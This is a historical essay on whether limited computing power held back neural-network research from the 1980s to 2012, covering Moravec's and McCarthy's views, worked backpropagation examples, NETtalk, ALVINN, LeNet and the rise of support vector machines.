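# Were neural networks held back by slow computers? The research of the 1980s and 1990s as a test of the compute-bottleneck thesis

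## What is the compute-bottleneck thesis, and how can neural networks test it?

The compute-bottleneck thesis is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) progressed slowly for decades mainly because researchers lacked computing power. Its best-known advocate is Hans Moravec, a roboticist who worked at Stanford University in the 1970s and later at Carnegie Mellon University. One way to test the thesis is to look at the history of artificial neural networks, which are programs, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that learn a task from examples by adjusting many internal settings. The main methods for training them existed by 1989. Neural networks had lost the interest of most researchers by the late 1990s, but in 2012 they outperformed rival methods in computer vision, running on far faster machines. A shortage of computing power would explain this gap, but researchers may also have lacked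 some mathematical tricks, enough examples to learn from, or the will to go on.

### Moravec's case for raw power

Moravec wrote *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) while he was a student at Stanford. In it he compared human vision with the PDP-10, the mainframe his laboratory used. He estimated that the visual system applies about a thousand simple operations, such as detecting edges, to a million-pixel image ten times a second. The PDP-10 took about 160 seconds to perform one such operation on an image of that size, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this figure roughly tenfold, because a flexible computer can skip some of the work, and concluded that vision alone would need about 100,000 PDP-10s. He thought this gap distorted the whole field, because researchers spent their effort on clever shortcuts that might not exist. He compared this to trying to design a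 perfect aeroplane around a feeble engine, and wrote that "with enough power anything will fly" and the refinements could come afterwards.

Two decades later, Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI programs tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware, and that from 1960 to 1990 researchers got almost none. He put the power available to a typical AI program at about 1 MIPS (a million machine instructions a second) throughout that period, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. He attributed this to researchers using ever less expensive machines. *Power and Presence* (1998), a chapter summary from his book *Robot*, traces the fall from ten-million-dollar machines in the mid-1960s to personal computers costing a few thousand dollars in the 1990s. Each generation of cheaper machines gave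 the individual researcher roughly the same speed as the last. After 1990 prices could fall no further, and the power available to AI programs began to double every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years, programs began to read text and recognise speech, and robots began to drive across the country.

Moravec used chess as a comparison. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, so chess escaped the freeze in computing power, and its programs improved steadily until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Moravec rated Deep Blue as equal to a 3-million-MIPS computer, but only at chess.

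He also argued that the best vision programs at 1 MIPS were hand-crafted, while those at 100 MIPS had so many adjustable parameters that a learning procedure set them better than a programmer could. He saw the same shift in programs that read print. This is close to a prediction that neural networks would succeed on faster machines, but Moravec did not make that prediction. In an exchange about the 1998 paper, he wrote that more specialised learning schemes seemed "much superior for robots".

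### McCarthy's objection

The orthodox view was that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's own adviser, held this view. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls the joke that the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

McCarthy responded to the student essay in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, a thousand times what Moravec had asked for. He thought that the computers of 1976 could reach it if programmed well enough. He also argued from Moravec's own figures that if brute force solved vision, Moravec should be able to show it working slowly. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take 160,000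 seconds, or just under two days, for one picture, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

This is a good argument against the claim that a known method merely ran too slowly, but a weaker one against the claim that slow computers held back research. Someone who waits two days for each picture can try very few ideas, and Moravec had written that faster machines would let people compare rival schemes by experiment. McCarthy partly granted this, noting that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase. But McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, still held that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". If a program needed a great deal of computation to match a person, he took that as proof that its designers did not understand the task.

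In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), Moravec called the view that hardware was sufficient plausible for reasoning but "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. His thesis is therefore more likely to hold for image recognition, the task for which neural networks became well known. Evidence against the thesis there would damage it badly, but evidence for it would tell us little about logic or planning.

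The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, raised two further objections. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess, where progress had followed hardware, because those fields seemed to need more computing power than was available. They chose problems they thought were limited by a lack of encoded knowledge, and Moravec's examples did not show that they were wrong. Hanson also asked why, if hardware set the pace of progress, nobody should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a simple model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with the whole budget would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error. He called computer power "the pacing factor"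 under the circumstances of the time, and accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers were suddenly given an enormous machine.

The thesis still has supporters. Albanie (2025), in *Reflections on 2025*, calls it the "Compute Theory of Everything" and says he came to accept it in 2021, when a simple vision system trained with far more computation beat the designs he had spent months on.

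### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. In the 1980s this was usually the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. Learning means finding good values for the weights. Units between the input and the output are called "hidden" because the task does not specify what they should compute.

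Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units A and B, and one output, with two layers of weights. To keep the arithmetic short, the output unit only adds up its weighted inputs. The inputs to the network are 1 and 2, and the correct answer is 1. Unit A has weights 0.4 and −0.2, so its total is 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0, which the logistic function turns into 0.5. Unit B has weights 0.2 and 0.4, so its total is 1.0 and its output is 0.731. The output unit weights A by 0.6 and B by 0.4, which gives 0.592. The usual measure of error is half the squared difference from the correct answer, here ½ × (0.592 − 1)² = 0.083.

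Gradient descent lowers this error. For every weight one computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step the other way. Backpropagation is an efficient way to get all the gradients at once, by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output backwards. At the output, the error changes at a rate of 0.592 − 1 = −0.408. The gradient for A's outgoing weight is that rate times A's output: −0.408 × 0.5 = −0.204. To go one layer further back, multiply −0.408 by the weight 0.6 that leads to A, then by the slope of the logistic function at A, which is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The result, −0.061, times each input gives the gradients for A's incoming weights. With a step of half the gradient, the whole update looks like this:

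| Connection | Weight before | Gradient | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to A | 0.400 | −0.061 | 0.431 |
| Input 2 to A | −0.200 | −0.122 | −0.139 |
| Input 1 to B | 0.200 | −0.032 | 0.216 |
| Input 2 to B | 0.400 | −0.064 | 0.432 |
| A to output | 0.600 | −0.204 | 0.702 |
| B to output | 0.400 | −0.298 | 0.549 |

Run forward again, the network now gives 0.788, and the error has dropped from 0.083 to 0.023. Training repeats this step over many examples.

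In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained a small network, with six inputs, two hidden units and one output, to recognise whether a row of six zeros and ones was symmetrical about its middle. No single input gives any evidence about symmetry, so a network without hidden units cannot do this. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows, the network had learned a solution in which each hidden unit gave mirror-image positions weights of equal size and opposite sign, so the inputs from a symmetrical row cancelled to zero. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so only a symmetrical row could cancel.

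Computation is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. For each example, a connection takes about two FLOP on the way forward (multiply, then add) and about four on the way back, two to pass the error signal down and two to accumulate the gradient. Training compute, the total arithmetic of a training run, is therefore roughly six times the number of connections times the number of examples shown, counting repeats. The symmetry network has 17 weights, including three constant offsets, and saw 64 × 1,425 = 91,200 examples. Its training therefore took about 9 million FLOP, or about nine seconds on a machine that does a million per second.

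A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so a low error on them proves little by itself. Researchers therefore keep some examples back and measure the test error on those. In the same paper, Rumelhart and his co-authors trained a second network on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees, and it answered the remaining four correctly.

Processing images takes much more computation. If every pixel of a 16 × 16 image connects to each of 256 hidden units, the layer needs 65,536 weights. A convolutional network instead slides a small filter, say 5 × 5 pixels, across the image and uses the same 25 weights at every position. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain in a *Nature* review that this suits images because neighbouring pixels tend to vary together and a pattern that appears in one place can appear anywhere. Sharing weights reduces their number more than it reduces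 the arithmetic. Applying the filter at 256 positions, with 25 multiplications at each, still takes 6,400 multiplications, about a tenth as many as the fully connected layer, and a useful layer has many filters.

### From 1986 to 2012

- 1986: Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams publish their paper on backpropagation. Several groups had found the procedure independently in the 1970s and 1980s, but few people had understood its use.
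- 1989: Yann LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories trains a convolutional network to read handwritten zip codes.
- Late 1990s: Machine-learning researchers largely abandon neural networks, and specialists in vision and speech ignore them.
- 2006: A group that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research had brought together revives interest with unsupervised pretraining, which trains the layers on unlabelled data before the whole network learns from labels.
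- 2009: Researchers use graphics processors (GPUs), which speed up training 10 or 20 times, to set a record in speech recognition.
- 2012: A convolutional network trained on GPUs wins the ImageNet contest in recognising photographs and nearly halves the best previous error rate.

The last date is when most of the vision community took notice. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory had its own claim to priority, objects in his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* (2015) that convolutional networks running on GPUs had already won a traffic-sign contest in 2011, with half the error rate of human subjects.

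### Strong form, weak form and rivals

The thesis has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, the methods of about 1990 would have succeeded if computers had simply been faster. In the weak form, faster computers were necessary, but other things were needed too. Moravec's "pacing factor" is closer to the weak form, since he expected faster machines to speed up the search for better methods. The strong form is still worth testing because evidence could clearly refute it, while the weak form is compatible with almost any history in which computers got faster.

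The most obvious rival explanation is McCarthy's view that the computers were adequate but the algorithms were missing. A second possibility is that there was too little data, since a network learns only from examples that somebody has to collect and label. Software may also have been lacking. Moravec recalled in his exchange with Hanson that special-purpose machines took about five years to become usable. His robot program never ran at more than about 40 MIPS on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, compared with 20 MIPS on the workstation on his desk.

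The remaining rival explanation is fashion. In Edge's *The Neural Net Reloaded*, neural networks faded after Steven Pinker and Alan Prince attacked them in 1988 as an explanation of how people acquire language, and returned after the victory of 2012. Some beliefs of the period do look like fashion. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton recall a common conviction that gradient descent would get trapped in poor local minima, settings that no small change can improve, even though the 1986 paper had reported that this happened very rarely and that a few extra connections usually fixed it. It is also hard to separate the effects of fashion from those of hardware. Moravec thought that AI laboratories had slow machines partly because McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they did not need fast ones.

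### Four predictions

Neural networks are a good way to test the thesis because the old methods were documented in enough detail to run again. Moravec's own examples mostly compare one program on an old machine with a different program on a new one. With neural networks, a researcher can change the machine and keep the program, or the reverse.

If the strong form of the thesis is true, a network from about 1990 should come close to the results of 2012 if it keeps its units and training procedure but grows as large and trains for as long as modern hardware permits. A fair test has to let the network grow, since much of the benefit of more computing power is that it makes larger networks possible. The test also has to account for the supply of examples. If the old network gets a million labelled photographs that nobody had in 1990, a success might be due to the photographs.

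Under the compute-bottleneck thesis, by contrast, new methods on old machines should gain little. This test keeps the amount of computation at its 1989 level and adds the inventions of the following decades. McCarthy's view implies a large improvement, and on this point he and Moravec differ most directly. If the error falls a long way without extra computation, the researchers of 1989 could have had that result on their own machines.

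Unlimited data without more computing power should not help either. A fair test of this has to hold computation fixed, because training on more data usually takes more computation. The amount of computation depends on how many examples the network processes, counting repeats. Ten sweeps through 10,000 examples take the same amount of arithmetic as one sweep through 100,000. An experimenter can therefore replace repeats with fresh examples without changing the amount of computation. If the test error then drops, lack of data was holding the network back.

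Finally, if the thesis is right, the old methods should have had no algorithmic fault that a realistic increase in speed couldn't overcome. The small network above shows one possible fault. The slope of the logistic function is never more than 0.25, so unless large weights compensate, the error signal shrinks at least fourfold at each layer it passes back through, and at least a thousandfold over five layers. If training time grows in proportion, a machine a thousand times faster can train only five more layers in the same time. Even if there was such a fault, one of Moravec's arguments would still hold, because researchers may have needed fast machines to discover a way around it. So it matters when each remedy appeared, and whether someone with a 1990 workstation could have found and tested it.

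## What did the neural networks of 1986 to 1998 achieve?

Between 1986 and 1998, researchers used backpropagation to train networks that turned text into speech sounds, steered a van and read handwritten digits. The largest of four well-known successes had about 60,000 adjustable weights, and none of the four took more than a few days to train on the machines of the time. A fifth, the backgammon program TD-Gammon, learned from games it played against itself.

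### Turning text into speech sounds

English spelling is hard to turn into sound by rule. The "a" is long in "gave" and "brave" but short in "have". Commercial speech synthesisers of the 1980s, such as DECtalk, looked up irregular words in a table and applied hand-written rules to the rest. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) used examples to train a network, NETtalk, to do this job. It received seven letters at a time and output the phoneme, or elementary speech sound, for the middle one. The text then moved along by one letter.

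Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, 26 for the letters of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 inputs fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. The outputs stood for features of speech, such as the position of the tongue or the stress on a syllable, and the program chose the phoneme whose features best matched them. The network had 18,629 weights, counting an adjustable threshold for each unit.

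The first training text was a transcript of 1,024 words spoken by a first-grader. Early in training, the network gave the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling. After ten passes through the text, a listener could understand the speech, and after 50 passes, 95% of the phonemes were correct. On the child's next 439 words, which were not used in training, the network got 78% of the phonemes right.

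Sejnowski and Rosenberg also trained a version with 120 hidden units on the 1,000 most common words in a pocket dictionary. It got 98% of phonemes right on those words and 77% on the whole dictionary of 20,012 words. Five training passes through the whole dictionary raised the second figure to 90%. Accuracy measured by whole words would be lower. If errors fell at random, a network that got 90% of phonemes right would pronounce only about half of six-phoneme words without a mistake.

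The machine was a VAX 11/780, a common minicomputer. During training it handled about two letters a second for a network with 10,000 weights, which implies about one letter a second for the larger NETtalk. At that speed, 50 passes through 1,024 words of about five letters each take roughly three days, consistent with the "few days" Sejnowski and Rosenberg reported. They wrote that their computing resources limited them to small networks, and that this was one reason they used a seven-letter window.

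Their other experiments give some idea of how much this limit affected their results. With no hidden units, accuracy on the 1,000 common words levelled off at 82%. Widening the window to 11 letters raised accuracy after 55 passes from 95% to 97.5%. A network with two hidden layers of 80 units had about as many weights as the one with 120 hidden units, but did slightly better on dictionary words it had not trained on, getting 80% instead of 77%. In later unpublished experiments, Sejnowski trained a network with the 11-letter window on 18,000 dictionary words, and it got 92% of phonemes right on the remaining 2,000. That is a large gain over 77%, but this network had both a wider window and eighteen times as many training words, so we can't tell whether computing power or data had been the tighter limit.

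### Steering a van

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University that carried a video camera, a laser range finder and several computers. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) describes the network's inputs as a camera image of 30 × 32 pixels, an 8 × 32 grid of distances from the range finder, and one number indicating whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. The network used only the blue part of the camera's colour signal, because the road stood out best there.

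These 1,217 inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 outputs, so the network had about 36,600 connections. Forty-five of the outputs represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the van steered in the direction whose unit was most active. The training target was a "hill" of activity across nine neighbouring direction units, peaking at the correct one, so a slightly wrong direction produced a smaller error than a badly wrong one. The last output was the network's estimate of whether the road was lighter or darker than the rest of the scene, and the program fed this back in with the next image.

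To train a network that could handle many kinds of road, Pomerleau would have needed many real pictures, taken in all sorts of conditions, and a change in the camera's angle would have made them all useless. He instead used a program that drew artificial roads. He trained the network on 1,200 of these pictures, going through the set 40 times. On new artificial pictures, it then chose a direction within two units of the correct one about 90% of the time.

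Training ALVINN took half an hour on Warp, a parallel computer with ten processors. Other groups at Carnegie Mellon had spent many months writing and tuning conventional vision programs to reach a similar standard. ALVINN drove accurately at half a metre per second on a real 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather. A conventional program had recently driven the same course just as accurately at twice the speed, but it ran on Warp, while ALVINN ran on an ordinary Sun computer inside the van. Pomerleau wanted tests in other weather and light before drawing firm conclusions from the comparison.

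A few more years of work removed much of the need for artificial roads. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes how ALVINN learned to drive in under five minutes by watching a human driver. It could now handle paved and unpaved single-lane roads and multi-lane roads, at up to 20 miles per hour. The network was also simpler than the first one. Training time was no longer much of an obstacle for this task at this resolution.

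### Reading zip codes

Both NETtalk and ALVINN were multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a convolutional network instead in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*. Their data were 9,298 handwritten digits from envelopes that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Contractors for the Postal Service had already found the zip codes and separated the digits. The researchers shrank each digit to a 16 × 16 greyscale image, then used 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing.

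The first hidden layer, H1, has 12 feature maps, each a grid of 8 × 8 units. Each unit takes its input from a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, and the patches of neighbouring units are two pixels apart, so a 16 × 16 image gives an 8 × 8 grid. All 64 units in a map share the same 25 weights, but each has its own bias, a constant added to the weighted sum of its inputs. The layer therefore has 19,968 connections (768 units with 26 each, including the bias) but only 1,068 numbers to learn (12 × 25 = 300 shared weights and 768 biases).

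The next layer, H2, repeats this on the output of H1, with 12 maps of 4 × 4 units. Each unit takes a 5 × 5 patch from each of eight of the 12 maps in H1, which gives it 200 inputs and lets it respond to combinations of the simple patterns found there. The units in a map again share their weights. The remaining layers are fully connected, as in an ordinary network. Each of the 30 units in H3 connects to all 192 units in H2, and each of the ten output units, one per digit, connects to all 30 units in H3.

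| Layer | Units | Connections | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 12 × 8 × 8 = 768 | 768 × 26 = 19,968 | 300 + 768 = 1,068 |
| H2 | 12 × 4 × 4 = 192 | 192 × 201 = 38,592 | 2,400 + 192 = 2,592 |
| H3 | 30 | 30 × 193 = 5,790 | 5,790 |
| Output | 10 | 10 × 31 = 310 | 310 |
| Total | 1,000 | 64,660 | 9,760 |

Without weight sharing, the network would have had to learn 64,660 separate parameters from 7,291 images. The two convolutional layers contain nine tenths of the connections, and so do most of the arithmetic, but they have only a little over a third of the free parameters.

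The researchers adjusted the weights after every image. On a large training set with many similar examples, they found this much faster than averaging the gradient over the whole set before each adjustment. The 1989 paper reports 23 passes through the training set (167,693 images, counting repeats) in three days on a SUN-4/260 workstation, or about a second and a half per image. After training, the network misread ten of the training digits (0.14%) and 102 of the test digits (5.0%).

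A post office can send doubtful cases to a human sorter, so the researchers also measured how many digits the network had to reject to misread only 1% of the rest, and found that it was 12.1%. In a follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) reduced this to about 9%, with a training set that also included 2,549 printed digits.

For comparison, LeCun and colleagues trained a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 40 units on the same digits. It had 10,690 weights, close to the convolutional network's 9,760 free parameters, but it misclassified 8.1% of the test digits, compared with 5.0% for the convolutional network. It also did worse on the training digits, misclassifying 1.6%. The improvement therefore came from the arrangement of the connections, which a researcher could devise on a slow computer. But this arrangement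 needed more computing power, because the convolutional network had six times as many connections to compute for each image.

Training the zip code network took three days, which was bearable. LeCun and colleagues contrasted this with a speech network trained by Alex Waibel, which had about 18,000 connections and took 18 days on an Alliant, a small supercomputer. Waibel had suggested building large networks out of smaller ones trained separately, because training a large one whole took too long. The Bell Laboratories group did not need to do this for zip codes. Training longer on the same images would also have corrected little, because the network got only ten training digits wrong.

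### LeNet-5 and bank checks

The Bell Laboratories group kept working on convolutional networks through the 1990s. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) reviewed methods for reading handwritten characters and compared them on a standard set of digits. The paper's network, LeNet-5, became the best known of the period.

LeNet-5 is similar in design to the zip-code network. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks (LeNet)* describes LeNet-5 as two convolutional layers with 5 × 5 filters, followed by three fully connected layers. The main change is a pooling step after each convolution. The zip-code network shrank its maps by moving the filter two pixels at a time, skipping the positions in between. LeNet-5 applies the filter at every position and then averages the results over 2 × 2 blocks, which preserves a pattern's approximate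 position while making the network less sensitive to small shifts.

LeNet-5 was also bigger than the 1989 network. Its input images had 32 × 32 pixels, four times as many as before, and it had 60,000 free parameters and about 340,000 connections, up from 9,760 and 64,660. The training set grew even more, from 7,291 digits to MNIST's 60,000. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits that became the standard test for such programs.

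LeNet-5 misread 0.95% of the MNIST test digits, and 0.8% when the researchers added distorted copies of the digits to its training set. The 1989 zip-code network's 5.0% error rate was measured on different digits, so the two networks' rates are not directly comparable. But a modern copy of the 1989 network misreads about 4% of MNIST digits when trained on only 7,291 of them, so the change of test explains little of the difference.

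Training the newer network took two to three days on a single 200 MHz processor in a Silicon Graphics server. The zip-code network had taken about as long nine years earlier, but the newer machine did roughly forty times as much arithmetic in that time. The researchers used the whole gain in speed for a larger network and more examples, and the error fell substantially. This fits the compute-bottleneck thesis, although they also had to obtain the extra examples.

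Running a trained network takes far less computation than training it. In 1989 the group put the zip-code network on a plug-in board for a personal computer. The board used a digital signal processor, a chip that multiplies and adds quickly, and classified more than 30 digits a second. The complete system, including the camera, processed 10 to 12 a second, and scaling the digits to size was the slowest step.

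LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, describes the group's attempt to go further with its own chips. One of these, ANNA, ran a convolutional network with 130,000 connections in about a millisecond, around 500 times faster than the best workstations. It came close to commercial use but lost out to ordinary signal processors running software. Raw speed mattered less than how well the whole system worked. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues were similarly practical in *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, which compared methods for reading digits on training time, recognition time and memory as well as accuracy.

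By the mid-1990s, AT&T, the parent company of Bell Laboratories, and its subsidiaries were widely using convolutional networks to read documents. According to LeCun, his group's system was reading between 10% and 20% of all bank checks in the United States by the end of the decade. This is a loose estimate from one of the system's developers, but even the lower figure would make it a large commercial success. The system reached that scale in the same years that most machine-learning researchers lost interest in neural networks.

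### What the networks could not do

All four systems worked on problems that people had already narrowed down. The networks usually failed on cases outside these limits. Most of the zip-code network's errors came from digits that the earlier processing had separated badly. NETtalk took in only seven letters at a time, so it could not use the grammar of a sentence to decide between the two pronunciations of "read", and it missed some of the information that determines stress.

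ALVINN had similar difficulty with forks in the road. Each branch was a correct answer, so the network might favour two very different directions at once, and the steering swung back and forth between them. Pomerleau listed forks and intersections as an area that clearly needed work. He also warned that a network trained only on good driving would never learn to return to the middle of the road after a mistake.

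None of the four could name the objects in an ordinary photograph. ALVINN came closest, since it worked on camera images of real outdoor scenes, but those images had only 960 pixels in one colour, and the network only had to find a road. Objects in photographs come in thousands of kinds and may appear at any size or angle, against any background, and partly hidden. Ranzato, Huang and colleagues still treated object recognition as unsolved in 2007, when they described learning reliable features from a limited number of labelled examples as a crucial step towards solving it.

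A rough calculation shows how far off object recognition in photographs was in 1989. A colour photograph of 256 × 256 pixels contains 768 times as many numbers as a 16 × 16 grey image of a digit. If the zip-code network had grown in proportion and been trained on the same number of images, 7,291, training on the SUN-4/260 would have taken more than six years instead of three days. The researchers could have shrunk the photographs, as Pomerleau did with his roads, but a small picture loses much of the detail that distinguishes objects. And 7,291 labelled photographs would have been very few for a task with thousands of categories. LeCun recalls that before the internet, large datasets existed for only a few tasks, such as handwriting and speech recognition. Slow computers could therefore explain the absence of good results on photographs, but so could a shortage of labelled pictures.

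The successes are more informative, because McCarthy had demanded to see a method working slowly before anyone blamed the computers, and by 1989 researchers could show him one. Backpropagation worked on real data, on machines that university and company laboratories already owned, as long as the images were small and the researchers framed the task well. They also had some reason to think that larger networks would do better, since NETtalk improved with more hidden units and a wider window, and the Bell Laboratories group got worse results with fewer feature maps. But the zip-code network made almost no mistakes on its training digits and misread one in twenty of the digits it hadn't been trained on, which suggests that on this task the group ran short of examples before it ran short of computer time.

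## Why did most researchers give up on neural networks in the late 1990s?

Neural networks were still in fashion in 1995, when the statistician Leo Breiman, reflecting on papers he had refereed, called networks trained with backpropagation "the current panacea" of machine learning (Breiman 1995). Within about five years most researchers in the field had moved to other methods, mainly the support vector machine. It was about as accurate as a neural network on the standard tests, but it was easier to use and had a better theory behind it. The compute-bottleneck thesis does not easily explain this shift, because researchers' computers were improving faster in those years than they had for decades.

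### Evidence of the decline

The most concrete evidence comes from NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), the main conference for research on neural networks. According to *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003), which gives no figures, the organisers pointed out in 2000 that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those naming support vector machines, Bayesian networks or variational methods were more likely to be. This may be because reviewers had turned against neural networks, or because the best researchers had already left the field.

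Most of the other evidence is anecdotal. In his notebook *neural nets*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi remembers the subject "virtually disappearing" from the NIPS proceedings. Deep Dojo's *firsthand history of deep learning* quotes a researcher who had to pressure students to work on neural networks, because the students were afraid their papers would be rejected. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a lecture at Princeton in 2008 still gave the impression that the subject was a backwater.

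None of these accounts gives figures for the number of papers, citations or grants. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, does report that attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low in about 1999. But that trend covers all of AI, and interest in neural networks was growing for much of that time. Computer scientists in the mid-1990s saw them as new and exciting.

The accounts also differ on when researchers lost interest. LeCun dates this to the mid-1990s, while Simard and colleagues, writing in 2003, date it to the previous five years. The researchers who left worked in machine learning. Hinton (2012), in the lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, notes that psychologists kept using networks as models of the mind and that companies used them to detect credit card fraud.

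### How a support vector machine works

A support vector machine separates examples into two classes. Each example is a list of numbers x with a label y of either +1 or −1. The simplest classifier computes w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The sign of the result is the predicted class, so the boundary between the classes is flat.

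Many boundaries may separate the training examples. A support vector machine uses the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example on either side. Scaling w and b so that w·x + b is exactly +1 or −1 for the nearest examples makes the margin equal to 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Training therefore means minimising ½‖w‖² while keeping y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every example. This problem is convex, because the quantity to minimise is shaped like a bowl and each condition only slices off a piece along a flat plane. What remains has one lowest point, which a correct program will find from any starting position.

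In *Support-Vector Networks*, Cortes and Vapnik (1995) extended the method to classes that overlap. Their version lets some examples fall on the wrong side of the margin, with a penalty that the user sets.

A flat boundary is too simple for most tasks, so the method first adds coordinates. For example, if five points lie on a line, with −2 and 2 in one class and −1, 0 and 1 in the other, no single cut separates the classes. Plotting each x at (x, x²) puts the first class at height 4 and the second at height 1 or below. The boundary with the largest margin is then a horizontal line at height 2.5, which corresponds to two cuts on the original line, at about −1.58 and 1.58. Removing the point at 0 would not move the boundary, because it depends only on the four points nearest to it, which are called the support vectors.

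Training and classification use the examples only through their dot products with one another. The dot product of (x, x²) and (z, z²) is xz + x²z², so a program can compute it from x and z without working out the new coordinates. A function that does this is called a kernel, and it saves much of the work for images. A 16 × 16 image of a digit has 256 pixels and about 183 million different products of four pixels. A program can get the dot product of two such lists, suitably weighted, by raising the dot product of the original images to the fourth power.

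The Bell Laboratories group that built the zip-code network and LeNet-5 also developed the support vector machine. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, recalls comparing neural networks with kernel methods in Paris in 1989. In 1991, Bernhard Boser, who co-wrote the zip-code paper, decided to program one of Vladimir Vapnik's algorithms, and the group added the kernel to create the support vector machine.

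A support vector machine was much easier to use than a neural network. Apart from the penalty for errors and the kernel, the user had little to set. Someone training a network had to choose the number of layers and units, the size of the starting weights, the size of each step and when to stop, and two runs from different starting weights could give different results. *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, lists repeatable results and the lower demand for expertise among the reasons people gave for preferring support vector machines.

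There was also a theory of why the method should work on new examples. Vapnik's 1991 paper *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* set out two principles. The first is to choose the function with the lowest training error. The second also limits the capacity of the family of functions to choose from, which is roughly the family's ability to fit arbitrary labels. With a wide margin, capacity can stay low regardless of the number of coordinates, so using 183 million products does not by itself make the method worse on new examples.

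Retraining a support vector machine without an example that is not a support vector changes nothing, so the machine still classifies that example correctly. If 4% of the training examples are support vectors, leaving out each example in turn can therefore produce errors on at most 4% of the examples.

### Accuracy or convenience?

Neural networks did not lose on accuracy, at least in reading digits. Simard and colleagues collected these published error rates on the MNIST test:

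| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Fully connected network, 1,000 hidden units | 1.6% |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.8% |
| Boosted LeNet-4 | 0.7% |
| Virtual support vector machine | 0.6% |

Boosting combines several networks, with the later ones trained more heavily on digits that the earlier ones got wrong. A virtual support vector machine trains once, makes slightly shifted copies of its support vectors, and trains again on those. Its 0.6% error rate dates from 2002. In 1998 the convolutional networks did at least as well as the best support vector machines. The gap between 0.8% and 0.6% is only 20 digits out of 10,000. In 2003 Simard and colleagues regained the record with a convolutional network that misread 0.4%.

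For most users, though, the first two rows mattered more. Simard and colleagues point out that a fully connected network, unlike a convolutional one, ignores the layout of an image, and would do equally well if someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. The same is true of an ordinary support vector machine. Data such as medical or financial records have no such layout, so people working with them chose between these two general-purpose methods. The two were almost equally accurate on MNIST, but the support vector machine was far less trouble to use.

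Networks also had simpler competitors. Breiman described how researchers at the Mayo Clinic had used neural networks to distinguish images of healthy and diseased bones with 95% accuracy. He got 96% on the same images with a few crude runs of CART, a program that builds decision trees.

Simard and colleagues wrote that research on neural networks had slowed by 2003 because people thought training them took "arcane black magic". They had tried several of the usual refinements, such as giving different parts of the network different step sizes, and found that none helped. They suggested that some of these techniques had arisen because computers used to be slow. If they were right, slow computers contributed to the slowdown indirectly, by encouraging techniques that made networks hard to use. But their own explanation for the unpopularity of convolutional networks among engineers was that the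 networks were complicated to program.

### Local minima and overfitting

The theoretical case against neural networks rested largely on two worries. One was that gradient descent would stop in a poor local minimum. Researchers saw little sign of this in practice, either in the 1986 experiments or in the zip-code network, which had learned nearly all its training digits. In 1995, Breiman asked why backpropagation did *not* end up in poor local minima.

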